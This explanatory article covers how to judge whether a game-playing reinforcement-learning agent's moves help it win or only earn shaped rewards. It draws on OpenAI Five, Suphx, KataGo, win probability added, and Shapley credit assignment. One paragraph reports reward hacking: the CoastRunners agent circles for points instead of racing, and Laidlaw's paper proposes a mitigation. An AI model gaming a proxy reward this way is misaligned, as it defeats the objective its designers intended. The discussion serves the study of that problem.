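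Winning was worth more than destroying a barracks, even though the listed reward was 5 for a win and 6 for a barracks, because the training program adjusted the rewards in two ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a loss gave −5 and winning instead of losing was worth 10. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. If future rewards were not discounted, the agent would have given up as much as 13 percentage points of win probability for it. This calculation doesn't show that OpenAI Five ever made such a trade. Destroying a barracks normally helps a team to win, so the agent would rarely have had to choose between the two.

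A single component on the list can also mislead. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill already earned a large reward, and the designers wanted to bring the total down. In a bar chart with one bar for each item on the list, the bar for kills would count against killing a hero even when the move's total reward was high. A reader would have to combine it with the bars for gold and experience to see why the agent attacked.

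In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It seemed weaker at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. It needed far more play to reach a given strength than an agent with shaped rewards, so for OpenAI Five, shaping mainly sped up learning.

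### Discounting

With discounting, a win that is n steps away is worth only γⁿw. If two actions would each lead to the end of the game in about n steps, the agent prefers the one less likely to win when its immediate gain in other rewards exceeds γⁿw times the loss in win probability. A weight w that is large enough near the end of a game can therefore be far too small at the start.

Berner and colleagues describe discounting by its horizon, which is the game time per step divided by 1 − γ. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full amount. They trained OpenAI Five with horizons that rose from 60 to 840 seconds, while a game lasts about 45 minutes. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the difference of 10 in reward between winning and losing counts for only 0.36 ten minutes before the end of the game. That is less than the 0.81 the agent earns at once for destroying a first-tier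 tower 20 minutes into the game. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the difference between winning and losing counts for 4.9 ten minutes before the end.

To test the effect, the researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several longer horizons. The longer the horizon, the more often the new agent beat the old one, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. This suggests that the shorter horizon had been causing the agent to lose games.

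Discounting also affects agents that estimate winning separately. Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent from the Chinese company Tencent for Honor of Kings, a team battle game of the same type as Dota 2. It won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against highly ranked members of the public. Its network makes five separate estimates of future reward:

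| Estimate | Examples of rewards, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Farming | Gold (0.005), attacking a monster (0.1) |
| Kills, deaths and assists | Killing an enemy hero (1), being killed (−1) |
| Damage | The hero's own health (3), hurting an enemy hero (0.3) |
| Pushing | Attacking turrets (1), attacking the enemy base (1) |
| Winning | Destroying the enemy base (2.5) |

The idea came from HRA, which failed in Cliffworld because each of its components predicted a different future. Ye and colleagues' five estimates avoid this fault because they all learn from the rewards that the same agent collects. The researchers wanted the split to make the estimates more accurate, and in their tests it made the agent stronger.

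The estimate for winning is discounted, so it isn't a win probability. With the agent's discount factor of 0.998, a certain win 1,000 steps away counts for only about 14% of its full reward. The estimate therefore rises as the end approaches, even if the chance of winning stays the same. It also applies to states rather than actions, so to compare two moves we would have to look at the states they lead to. During training, the network that produces the estimate also receives information about the opponents that is hidden from the part that chooses the moves. This may make the estimate better informed, but we can't use the estimate to tell what information the agent had when it moved.

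### Points that do not convert evenly into wins

Even without shaping or discounting, points are a poor measure of winning if their effect depends on the state of the game. Chess makes this easy to calculate. Programs such as Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chess website Lichess publishes the formula it uses to convert these into a chance of winning:

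Win% = 50 + 50 × [2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1]

The curve is steep when the position is equal and almost flat when one side is far ahead:

| Change in evaluation | Win% before | Win% after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From equality to one pawn behind | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| From equality to three pawns behind | 50.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| From nine pawns ahead to eight | 96.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
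| From nine pawns ahead to six | 96.5 | 90.1 | 6.4 |

An agent that maximises its average evaluation can therefore choose the wrong move. Suppose a safe move leaves it two pawns ahead for certain, while a risky one leaves it nine pawns ahead half the time and four pawns behind the other half. The risky move has the higher average evaluation, 2.5 pawns against 2, but by Lichess's formula it gives a 57.6% chance of winning, compared with 67.6% for the safe move.

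The exact figures depend on who is playing. Lichess fitted its curve to games between strong players, rated around 2300. According to a post on its forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Stockfish's documentation gives a much steeper curve, on which an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning, an almost 50% chance of a draw and hardly any chance of losing. Lichess's formula gives 59% for the same advantage and has no separate figure for draws. Any conversion from points to wins therefore needs to state which players it applies to and how it counts draws.

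Designers of game agents have dealt with uneven conversion in several ways. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) does so for Mahjong, a four-player game that lasts 8 to 12 rounds on the site used to test the agent. Each round has a score, but the reward for the whole game depends only on the players' final ranking by total score. A player with a big lead may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win the last round to stay safely in first, so the leader can play well and still get a negative score for that round.

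Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the final game reward from the rounds played so far. They then rewarded the agent for the change in this prediction:

reward for round k = prediction after round k − prediction after round k − 1

As with the potentials above, all the predictions except the first and last cancel when these rewards are added up over a whole game, so the agent can't gain by winning rounds that make no difference to its final rank. One weakness is that the network learned from the games of top human players, so its predictions describe how the game would go for those players. Suphx may do better or worse from the same scores.

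To test the change, the researchers compared an agent that learned from round scores with one that learned from the predictions. Each trained on 1.5 million games and then played a million games against three copies of a weaker agent. The agent trained on predictions reached a higher rank. In one example, the agent had a good hand and a large lead in the last round. The version trained on round scores made a risky discard to try to win the round, while the one trained on predictions made a safe discard and kept first place.

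In another last round, by contrast, the agent was in fourth place and needed more than 12,000 points to move up. After simulating the rest of the round many times, it gave up an easy win that would have earned points but left it in fourth place, and played for a larger hand that it was less likely to complete. Suphx also had a fixed rule against declaring a winning hand in the last round if doing so would still leave it in last place.

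The agent's record on the site also shows that a player can win fewer rounds and still get better results. Suphx won 22.8% of its rounds, slightly fewer than the 23.1% won by an earlier program, Bakuuchi. But Suphx finished first in 29.3% of its games and last in 18.7%, compared with 28.0% and 22.4% for Bakuuchi. The two programs differ in many ways, so these figures are weaker evidence for the effect of changing the reward than the direct comparison is.

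In Go, the margin of victory doesn't affect who wins, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ignored it. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and not the size of its lead (VentureBeat, 2017). Okun, reporting from the same event in China, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get to within half a point. Some moves by a program like this look like mistakes when judged by points, even if they don't reduce its chance of winning.

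This makes such a program less useful to people who want to analyse their own games, since it may treat moves that differ by many points as equally good. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore gave the program KataGo a second objective. It earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a term for the final score difference x:

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, x₀ is the expected score at the start of KataGo's search, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterward. The arctangent curve is steepest around the expected score and flattens on both sides, so it encourages KataGo to pick up likely points but gives it little incentive to chase an improbable large gain.

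In KataGo's formula, on a full-size board with c = 0.4, finishing one point above the expected score is worth about as much as 0.7 percentage points of win probability. Finishing ten points above it is worth about 6 percentage points, and no surplus is worth more than 20. KataGo can still choose a move that gains points over one with a better chance of winning, but the formula limits how much of that chance it will give up. By contrast, OpenAI Five's rewards for gold keep growing with the amount of gold it collects.

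### Wrong value estimates

Errors in the agent's estimates can also cause a disagreement, even if the agent is rewarded only for winning. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks Guard wins 50% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Its winning component is then 2.5 for Guard and 2.75 for Capture, so the chart shows a winning bar of +0.25 for capturing. We would convert that to a gain of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning, when capturing actually lowers it by 15.

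Such errors are more common among the actions the agent chooses than among actions sampled at random. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, and overrating an action makes it more likely to be chosen.

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with an extra output that predicts its chance of winning. They replayed the first game of its match against the world champions through successive versions of a second agent, which they had trained from scratch. The predictions of an early, weak version already partly reflected which situations lead to a win, and those of later versions came steadily closer to the predictions of the agent that had played the match. At about 18 minutes, after its team had killed three enemy heroes in a row, that agent's predicted chance of winning was 95%, and it did win. But agreement between two similar agents doesn't prove that either one's predictions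 are right, and a single game can't show whether forecasts of 95% come true 95% of the time.

The same output helped OpenAI Five choose its heroes before a match. It gave a low value to Earthshaker, contrary to what experienced players think, because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's skills. That value may well have been accurate for OpenAI Five, but it would have been wrong as advice to a human team.

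### When correlation with winning is enough

Designers can reply that they choose shaped rewards because these correlate with winning. In Dota 2, teams that destroy more towers and collect more gold do tend to win. Berner and colleagues set their rewards at the start of the project, made only minor changes later, and found that the choice worked fairly well. This is a good answer if the aim is to train a strong agent, and designers can check it by counting the agent's wins.

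The correlation between captures and wins across games is less convincing as a defence of explanations. It may arise partly because a player who is already ahead has more chances to capture. To explain a move, we need to compare the actions available in that position, and a correlation across games doesn't guarantee that rewards and the chance of winning lead to the same choice there. They do if, whenever one action earns more in other rewards than another but wins less often, the extra reward is smaller than w times the drop in the chance of winning.

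Suppose that a capture raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points in nine out of ten positions and lowers it by 15 points in the tenth. On average, a capture then adds 3 points. Rewarding captures could well make the agent stronger, and it would be fair to say that captures generally help it win. But it would be false one time in ten to say that a particular capture helps the agent win.

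Training can also weaken the correlation. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, studies rewards that stand in for the true objective and are reliable only within a certain range of behaviour. An agent that pursues such a reward can move outside that range and do worse at the true objective. In CoastRunners, the score may well be a fair guide to progress for players who are trying to finish the race, but not for an agent that has learned to circle. Laidlaw proposes letting the agent pursue the reward while keeping it close to some reference behaviour, which worked better than existing methods in realistic tests. For a game agent, the reference could be the play of experienced people. A correlation found in their games becomes less trustworthy as the agent's play departs from theirs, so it is least trustworthy for the unusual moves that people most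 want explained.

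## Measuring one move by the change in win probability

To find out whether a particular move helped, we can estimate the player's chance of winning just before the move and again just after it. The difference is the win probability added, or WPA:

WPA = W(s′) − W(s)

W(s) is the probability of winning from the state before the move, and W(s′) is the probability from the state after it. If the chance of winning rises from 40% to 55%, the move has a win probability added (WPA) of +0.15. A capture or a point counts only as much as it changes the probability of winning.

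### From baseball to Counter-Strike

The idea comes from baseball. Mills and Mills (1970), in *Player Win Averages*, used records of about 155,000 plays from one season to simulate thousands of games from each of nearly 8,000 situations, defined by the inning, score, outs and runners on base. They then scored every play by how much it changed the team's chance of winning. Their best-known example is Bobby Thomson's home run, which won the 1951 National League pennant for the New York Giants. Teams in the Giants' situation won 26.4% of the simulated games, so the home run added 73.6 percentage points. Mills and Mills counted the same amount against Ralph Branca, who threw the pitch.

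Most baseball statistics give an event the same value whenever it happens. Palmer (2016), in *Player Win Averages (1946-2015)*, compares this approach with measuring the change in win probability, using the example of a single that sends a runner to third base with one out. Based on the average number of runs it produces, the hit is always worth about 0.06 wins. In the last half of the ninth inning with the score tied, it can add about 0.20 to the chance of winning. A fixed reward of 3 for every capture similarly ignores how much each capture changes the chance of winning.

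Xenopoulos, Doraiswamy and Silva (2020), in *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike*, applied the method to a shooting game between two teams of five. In each round, one side tries to plant and explode a bomb and the other tries to prevent it, and either side can also win by eliminating its opponents. The researchers trained a model on 55 million game states from professional matches to estimate each side's chance of winning the round from the map, the time elapsed, the state of the bomb, the players' distances from the bomb sites, and each team's equipment value, surviving players and remaining health.

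The model can update its estimate after every footstep, but Xenopoulos and colleagues count only damage to an opponent as an action. They credit the attacker with the change in the team's chance of winning and give the victim the same amount with the opposite sign. In one round, a player called ZywOo was left alone against two opponents, and his team had less than a 3% chance of winning. With 13 of his 100 health points left, he killed one opponent with a shot that added 67 percentage points to that chance, though it would count the same as any other kill in a simple tally. He then killed the second opponent.

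The researchers checked whether the measure gives consistent results for the same player. They used 479 players who had each played at least 100 rounds a month, and compared WPA per round with older statistics, including a rating from the Counter-Strike website HLTV:

| Measure | Correlation from one month to the next | Correlation with kill–death ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WPA per round | 0.40 | 0.73 |
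| Kill–death ratio | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Rounds with a kill, assist, survival or trade | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| HLTV Rating 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Damage per round | 0.24 | 0.67 |

WPA was significantly more stable than every other measure except the kill–death ratio. It also overlapped much less with that ratio than HLTV's rating did. The player with the second-highest WPA, KSCERATO, was only 27th by HLTV's rating. WPA therefore seems to measure something real about players that a count of kills misses. But a stable average doesn't prove that WPA values any single action correctly, and there are no known true values to check against.

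Counting only damage also limits what the measure can explain. A player who moves into a good position gets no credit until a shot hits someone, and a victim loses credit even if none of their decisions was at fault. Planting the bomb can greatly change the chance of winning, but no player gets credit for it. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that the blame would be hard to assign. If three defenders are alive when the bomb is planted, splitting the blame equally might punish one who had no part in losing the site.

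Any division of credit among several players is partly a convention. In August 2025, HLTV introduced Round Swing, a measure that starts from the change in win probability caused by each kill. Dust2.us' *HLTV launches Rating 3.0* explains that HLTV divides this change according to who fired the final shot, who did the rest of the damage and who blinded the victim with a grenade, and also considers whether the kill avenged a teammate. Dust2.us' *HLTV releases update for Rating 3.0* reports that two months later HLTV gave damage more weight and the final shot less, which changed the players' credit even though the kills' effect on the rounds was the same.

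### Using goals instead of wins

In soccer, goals are rare and most actions have no visible effect on the score. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, therefore look only a short way ahead. Their measure, VAEP, uses the chance that a team will score or concede a goal within the next ten actions:

VAEP = (change in the chance of scoring) − (change in the chance of conceding)

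Their main example is the attack that led to Barcelona's last goal in a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in 2017. Near the goal, Lionel Messi passed the ball backwards, away from a crowd of players. The pass raised the chance of scoring from 0.08 to 0.17, so it earned +0.09. Aleix Vidal then scored, and his shot earned the remaining +0.83.

VAEP can thus recognise a good pass that doesn't move the ball towards the goal. But it measures contributions to goals, and a goal counts the same whether or not it affects the result. Barcelona were already leading 2–0 in the 93rd minute and had almost certainly won, so Vidal's shot would have a WPA close to zero. *Cracking the Black Box* (Sun, Davis and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure similar to VAEP for ice hockey and soccer, the change in a team's chance of scoring the next goal.

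### Why the changes add up to the result

WPA has a useful property that VAEP lacks. Suppose that a game passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and that we add up all the changes in one side's chance of winning:

[W(s₁) − W(s₀)] + [W(s₂) − W(s₁)] + … + [W(sₙ) − W(sₙ₋₁)] = W(sₙ) − W(s₀)

When the changes are added up over a game, all the probabilities between the first and the last cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping. At the end of the game, W(sₙ) is 1 if the side has won and 0 if it has lost, so the sum is the result minus the starting probability. In an even game, the sum is +0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser.

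The sum includes everything that happens in the game, not only one player's moves. An agent whose own moves added up to −0.1 could still win an even game if good luck and the opponent's mistakes added +0.6. Palmer gives a baseball example in which a win is worth 500 points above an even start. In a badly pitched game, the winning team's batters might earn 900 points while its pitchers lose 400.

A few moments may also make up most of the total. Palmer found that in 2015, the ten most critical times at bat for Mike Trout, one of baseball's best hitters, carried about as much weight as his two hundred least critical ones.

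Because the changes add up this way, we can divide a result among the events of a game without counting anything twice. If we leave some events out, the rest no longer account for the whole result. In the Counter-Strike study, for example, the changes caused by movement, the bomb and the passing of time aren't credited to any player.

The win probability added (WPA) by each move sums to the correct total even if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a useless model gives both sides a 50% chance until the game ends. Every move before the last has a WPA of zero, the last has +0.5 for the winner, and the total is correct. So a correct total doesn't show that the values of the individual moves are correct.

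### What the move is compared with

The chance of winning before a move depends on what we expect the player to do next. WPA therefore always compares the move with the play we expected, even though the formula doesn't show this comparison. The comparison matters a great deal in the running example, where Capture leads to a win 55% of the time and Guard 70%.

The agent always captures in this position, so its chance of winning is 0.55 both before and after the move, and the capture has a WPA of zero. If the agent instead chose each action half the time and otherwise played as before, its chance before the move would be 0.625, and the same capture would have a WPA of −0.075.

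| Baseline | Chance of winning with the baseline | Win contribution of Capture |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own habit, always Capture | 0.55 | 0 |
| Either action half the time | 0.625 | −0.075 |
| Guard | 0.70 | −0.15 |

All three figures are correct, but only the last shows that the agent had a better move. An action's WPA measured against the agent's own policy, averaged over everything that might follow, is the action's advantage in a game that rewards only winning. It is therefore zero for any move that the policy always makes.

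As a result, an agent that always makes the same move in a given state scores zero on every move, including its worst mistakes, if we know its chances of winning exactly and measure them immediately after each move, before any dice roll or reply. All the changes then come from the opponent and from chance. Using the agent's usual play as the baseline helps find moves that depart from it, but can't show whether that play is good.

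Mills and Mills chose the average play of the league as their baseline. They note that if players hit game-winning home runs every day, a player who failed to hit one would be below average. This baseline suits comparing players, since a score above zero means someone did better than a typical player would have done. Their simulations also let average players finish the game, whoever is actually on the field. In chess, too, the chance of winning from a position depends on who is playing. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out that grandmasters in slow games turn an advantage of 1.5 pawns into a win far more often than club players in fast ones do.

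An analyst can also compare a move with perfect play. Take a game without chance or hidden information, and let W*(s) be the result if both sides play perfectly from state s, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. When it is the player's turn, the best available move determines this value:

W*(s) = the largest W*(s′) that any legal move can reach

No move can lead to a value above the largest one, so the change W*(s′) − W*(s) is never positive. It is zero for a best move and negative for any other. The opponent's moves can change the value only in the player's favour, for the same reason. If we add up a whole game, we get:

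result − starting value = (what the opponent's mistakes gave away) − (what the player's mistakes gave away)

This kind of measure records only mistakes. A brilliant sacrifice that is the only way to win and an obvious recapture both score zero. In practice, chess engines can only estimate the values, and their estimates sometimes rise after a move because they have searched further ahead.

Lichess uses such a measure to grade chess moves. It compares its Win% figures before and after the move and converts the loss into an accuracy score:

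Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669

A move that doesn't lower the win probability scores 100%. The score falls to about 80% for a move that lowers it by 5 percentage points, 64% for 10 points and 40% for 20 points.

We can give credit for finding a good move by comparing the best move with the second best. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) calculates this gap from Stockfish's win rates as one of several signs that a position makes a good puzzle. In the running example, Guard would score +0.15. The paper also measures how much the engine's assessment of the best move changes between a shallow and a deep search, which helps distinguish a surprising move from an obvious one.

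When a game has hidden information, the best move depends on what the player believes about that information. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) separately scores the actions and beliefs of language models playing such games. It compares each action with the best response to the model's stated belief, and compares that belief with the one that follows from equilibrium play. A model that chooses sensibly based on a wrong belief loses credit only for the belief.

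Some games also have a natural default move, such as passing in Go. Nearly every reasonable move early in the game is better than a pass, so this baseline shows how much a move is worth but rarely identifies a mistake.

The best alternative is usually the right baseline for judging whether a move was good. When the best alternative is hard to identify, as it can be in a complicated game, comparing the move with one named alternative is more reliable.

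### Importance scores for winning and other events

*Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, by Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, presents a measure that compares an action with the average of its alternatives. The user chooses a predicate, which is a statement that is either true or false in any given state, such as "the agent has won". The method, history explanation based on predicates (HXP), then finds the actions in a record of the agent's play that did most to make the predicate come true.

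The method considers each action in turn. It follows all the ways the game could continue if the agent takes that action and then keeps to its policy for a set number of steps, k. The probability that the predicate d is true at the end is U(s, a). The method calculates the same probability for every other action available in that state and subtracts their average:

importance(s, a) = U(s, a) − average of U(s, a′) over the other actions a′

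The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the predicate always comes true after this action and never after any other. If the predicate is "win" and k is large enough to reach the end of the game, the score is a win contribution measured against the average alternative. The running example has only one alternative, so Capture scores 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15.

Saulières and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and to each side with probability 0.2. For one record of five moves, the researchers asked which move contributed most to a fall. The second move scored 0.315, and the other four had negative scores, from −0.119 to −0.323.

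That second move carried at least a 60% risk of falling into a particular hole, but the agent slipped sideways and survived. Simply comparing the states before and after the move could make it look harmless. The importance score reflected the danger because it covers all possible outcomes of the action, not just the one that occurred. The score was well below 0.6 because the other moves were risky too, and must have ended in a hole at least 28% of the time on average.

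In Connect4, two players drop tokens into seven columns and try to line up four. Saulières and colleagues trained agents that won at least 96% of their games against a random player. They then examined the last five moves of one agent in a game it lost. The moves' importance scores for losing were −0.053, −0.082, −0.046, 0.234 and 0.256. The last two moves, which had the two highest scores, had each given the opponent an opportunity to win.

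Users can also choose a predicate other than the final result. The researchers tested "three in a row" in Connect4 and whether a drone obtained the maximum reward in a drone game. An analyst could score the same move once for three in a row and once for winning. If the first score were high and the second negative, the move would be one that earns reward but lowers the chance of winning.

A score for winning covers only wins that come within about k steps. Saulières and colleagues set k to the length of the record, which was five in their examples, so a move that prepares a win ten turns later could score close to zero.

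### The cost of an exact score

The computation needed grows quickly as we look further ahead. If the opponent has seven possible replies at each turn, five turns can go 7⁵ = 16,807 ways, and each further turn multiplies that number by seven. Saulières and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to remove this difficulty in general.

Their proof uses a network of n points, some of which are joined by lines. An agent colours the point it is on red and then jumps at random to a point it hasn't visited. The predicate is that all the red points are joined to one another, which makes them a clique. Every set of k points that includes the starting point is equally likely, so the probability that the predicate comes true is:

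(number of cliques of k points that include the starting point) / (number of sets of k points that include it)

Anyone who could calculate this probability for every starting point could therefore count the cliques in the network. Counting cliques is #W[1]-hard, so there is very probably no exact method whose running time grows as a fixed power of n, however large k becomes. The proof concerns exact scores, so it doesn't rule out good estimates from a random sample of continuations.

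Saulières and colleagues saved time by assuming that the last few steps of every continuation go in the most likely way. Doing this for the last four steps in Connect4 cut the average calculation from 21.5 seconds to 0.33. But the shortcut can change which move is rated most important. Across the settings they tried, the approximate and exact methods agreed on that move in about 87% of the records for Frozen Lake and 76% for Connect4. In the lost game described above, the approximation with four assumed steps picked the fourth move instead of the fifth.

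The method also requires the probability of each outcome of an action, which in Connect4 depends on how the opponent replies. For the approximation, the researchers used the most likely reply under the policy of the agent's training partner, so a different opponent could produce different scores.

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes another way to deal with long records. The method first finds the most important action in the last few steps. It then replaces the original predicate with a description of what mattered in the state where the agent took that action, and looks for the earlier action that did most to bring that situation about. It repeats this back through the record, so it only has to calculate short continuations.

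If the user asks about winning, only the scores near the end of the record measure how much an action helped to win. Earlier scores measure how much an action helped to reach an intermediate situation, so a chain of high scores doesn't show that the earliest action made a win much more likely.

### The problem with an average alternative

Comparing an action with the average alternative can make a mediocre move look excellent. Suppose a move wins 68% of the time and the player has six alternatives, five that always lose and one that wins 70% of the time. The alternatives average 0.70 / 6, or about 0.12, so the move scores +0.56. Compared with the best alternative, it scores −0.02.

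Adding bad options can even change a negative score to a positive one. Suppose the agent in the running example had four more legal actions, all of which lose immediately. The alternatives to Capture would then win 0.70 / 5 = 14% of the time on average, and Capture would score +0.41. That score would make Capture look like one of the agent's best decisions, even though it would still be a mistake, with a win probability 15 percentage points lower than Guard's.

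This baseline measures how much better the move was than a legal move picked at random from the others. It can help a user find the moments when a careless move would have greatly reduced the agent's chance of winning, which is close to what Saulières and colleagues intended. In most board games, though, a large share of the legal moves are ones no competent player would consider, so being better than them is weak evidence of a good decision. A user who wants to know whether the agent chose well should also see the comparison with the best alternative.

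### Why this is still an explanation of one decision

WPA and importance scores for winning can take the rest of the game into account, but they are still local explanations. The continuations used to calculate Capture's −0.15 all start from the same position, and the comparison changes only the action taken there.

The same kind of action can have a very different value in another game situation. Thomson's home run added 73.6 percentage points to his team's chance of winning. By Mills and Mills' figures, a ninth-inning home run by a team already six runs ahead adds at most half a point. Neither number measures how much home runs contribute to winning in general.

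## Separating a move from luck, later play and other players

Analysts usually measure the win probability added (WPA) by a move after the dice roll and the opponent's reply, so the figure mixes the agent's decision with events the agent didn't control. WPA also credits each move separately, although several moves may produce a result together.

### Skill and luck in a single move

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with two people who each buy a ticket in a fair lottery, and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but both tickets had the same expected value, so we call the winner lucky.

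To apply this idea to a long game, they treat chance as an imaginary player called nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature then chooses the next state with the probabilities that the rules prescribe. Nature's choice has an advantage, just as the agent's does. In a game that rewards only winning, without discounting, the two advantages add up to the change in win probability:

W(s′) − W(s) = [Q(s, a) − W(s)] + [W(s′) − Q(s, a)]

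Here W(s) is the chance of winning before the agent acts. Q(s, a) is the chance after the agent acts but before nature chooses, averaged over nature's possible choices. W(s′) is the chance after nature has chosen. The first bracket is the advantage of the action, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill, and the second is luck.

Suppose in the running example a die decides how hard the enemy can strike back after a capture. A roll of 4 or more leaves the agent with an 80% chance of winning and a lower roll leaves it with 30%, which averages to the 55% given earlier. Suppose also that the agent chooses Capture and Guard equally often, so its chance of winning before it chooses is 62.5%.

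| | Roll of 4 to 6 | Roll of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the choice | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Chance after Capture, before the roll | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Chance after the roll | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of Capture | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Luck | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total change (WPA) | +0.175 | −0.325 |

When the roll is good, the capture has a positive WPA and looks like a good move. The split shows that the decision lowered the agent's chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points and the roll then raised it by 25.

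Later play doesn't affect these figures, because we calculate all the probabilities as if the same policy makes the later choices. If the agent blunders three turns later, the loss counts against the blunder, not the earlier move. The opponent's reply is harder to separate from luck. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, its reply counts as chance, so its mistakes count as the agent's good luck. To separate the effect of the dice from that of the opponent, we can also estimate the chance of winning after the roll and before the reply.

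"Skill" is a slightly misleading name for the first bracket, because the bracket is zero for any move the agent always makes, good or bad. For such a move, the whole change in win probability counts as luck.

Adding up the changes over a whole game gives:

result = W(s₀) + (sum of the agent's advantages) + (sum of the luck)

Luck averages to zero over many games, and researchers who evaluate poker programs subtract terms of this kind to get steadier results. Pan and Schölkopf also use the equation to derive the well-known policy improvement lemma. By this lemma, in a game that rewards only winning, a new policy's chance of winning equals the old policy's chance plus the total advantage, measured against the old policy, that the new one collects in an average game.

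Measuring luck requires an average over all the possible chance outcomes. This is easy for one die, but in a large game the probabilities are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf train a separate model to estimate them. They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Agents that learned with the luck term scored higher than agents that learned without it in the games with randomness. The term made no difference in the games without randomness, as the theory predicts. These results show that separating out luck helps learning, but not whether the luck assigned to any single event was right.

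### Why chance events alone understate luck

Luck can also be measured for a game as a whole. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, asked how much of the variation in poker results comes from the cards. Imagine that two players play a hand many times with the deck in the same order, and that we record the average profit. The share due to chance is the variation in this average from one deck to another, divided by the total variation in profit:

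share due to chance = Var(E[profit | cards]) / Var(profit)

Cloud and Laber estimated this share with a neural network trained on 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack. For most of the 33 human players, it was between 0% and 2%. The estimates were erratic for players with few hands. For example, the estimate for one player with only 76 hands was 48.5%.

The 2% figure for poker is surprisingly low because, as Cloud and Laber explain, the formula counts only the average effect of the cards. It leaves out the players' own random choices and how these interact with the cards. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, so its share due to chance is zero, although the result is pure luck if both players choose at random. If a die replaces one of the players, the share is still zero, because no roll favours either side on average.

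Pan and Schölkopf's split handles this case better. Against an opponent who chooses at random, rock, paper and scissors all have an advantage of zero, and the whole result counts as luck.

### Dividing a result among several moves

The effect of one move can depend on another, just as the effect of a card depends on how people play it. Suppose an agent has dug a moat and built a wall, and has an 80% chance of winning. With only one of these defences, its chance would still be 80%, but with neither it would be 50%.

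Removing either the moat or the wall alone changes nothing. Changing one move at a time therefore gives each defence a contribution of zero, although together they add 30 percentage points. The opposite error occurs when a defence works only if both parts are in place. Removing either part then loses 30 points, so the two contributions add up to 60, twice the real effect.

WPA avoids double counting because it credits moves in the order they are played. If the agent rarely builds either defence, the first one it builds gets nearly all of the 30 points and the second gets almost nothing. But building them in the opposite order would have swapped their credit.

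The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. Here we take the defences away one by one and record what each removal costs:

| Order of removal | Loss when the moat goes | Loss when the wall goes |
|---|---|---|
| Moat, then wall | 0 | 30 |
| Wall, then moat | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 |

For a game with T actions, write f(Z) for the loss when we remove all the actions in a set Z. The Shapley value of action i is:

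φᵢ = sum over all sets Z without i of [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z with i) − f(Z)]

|Z| is the number of actions in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the actions in Z go before action i. For the moat, it is ½ for both possible sets, so the value is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 0) = 15.

The values add up to the total effect. Two actions that make the same difference in every combination get the same value, and an action that never makes a difference gets zero. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has these three properties and also makes an action's value for the sum of two results equal to the sum of its values for each.

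The moat has a Shapley value of 15, but the agent would have lost no points if it had lost only the moat. Each defence would also have a value of 15 if both were essential. To tell a spare defence from an essential one, we still need to know what happens when we remove just one.

### Replaying a game with other actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the Shapley value to divide the result of one recorded game among the agent's actions. Removing an action from a game leaves a gap, so they replace it with one chosen by a baseline policy. If Y is the recorded result and Y_Z the result of a replay in which the baseline chooses the actions in Z, then:

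f(Z) = Y − average of Y_Z

The replay starts from the same state as the recorded game. At each step, a simple rule determines the action:

- If the action is in Z, the baseline policy chooses it.
- If it isn't in Z and the replay is in the recorded state for that step, the agent repeats its recorded action.
- If it isn't in Z but the state is different, the agent's own policy chooses afresh.

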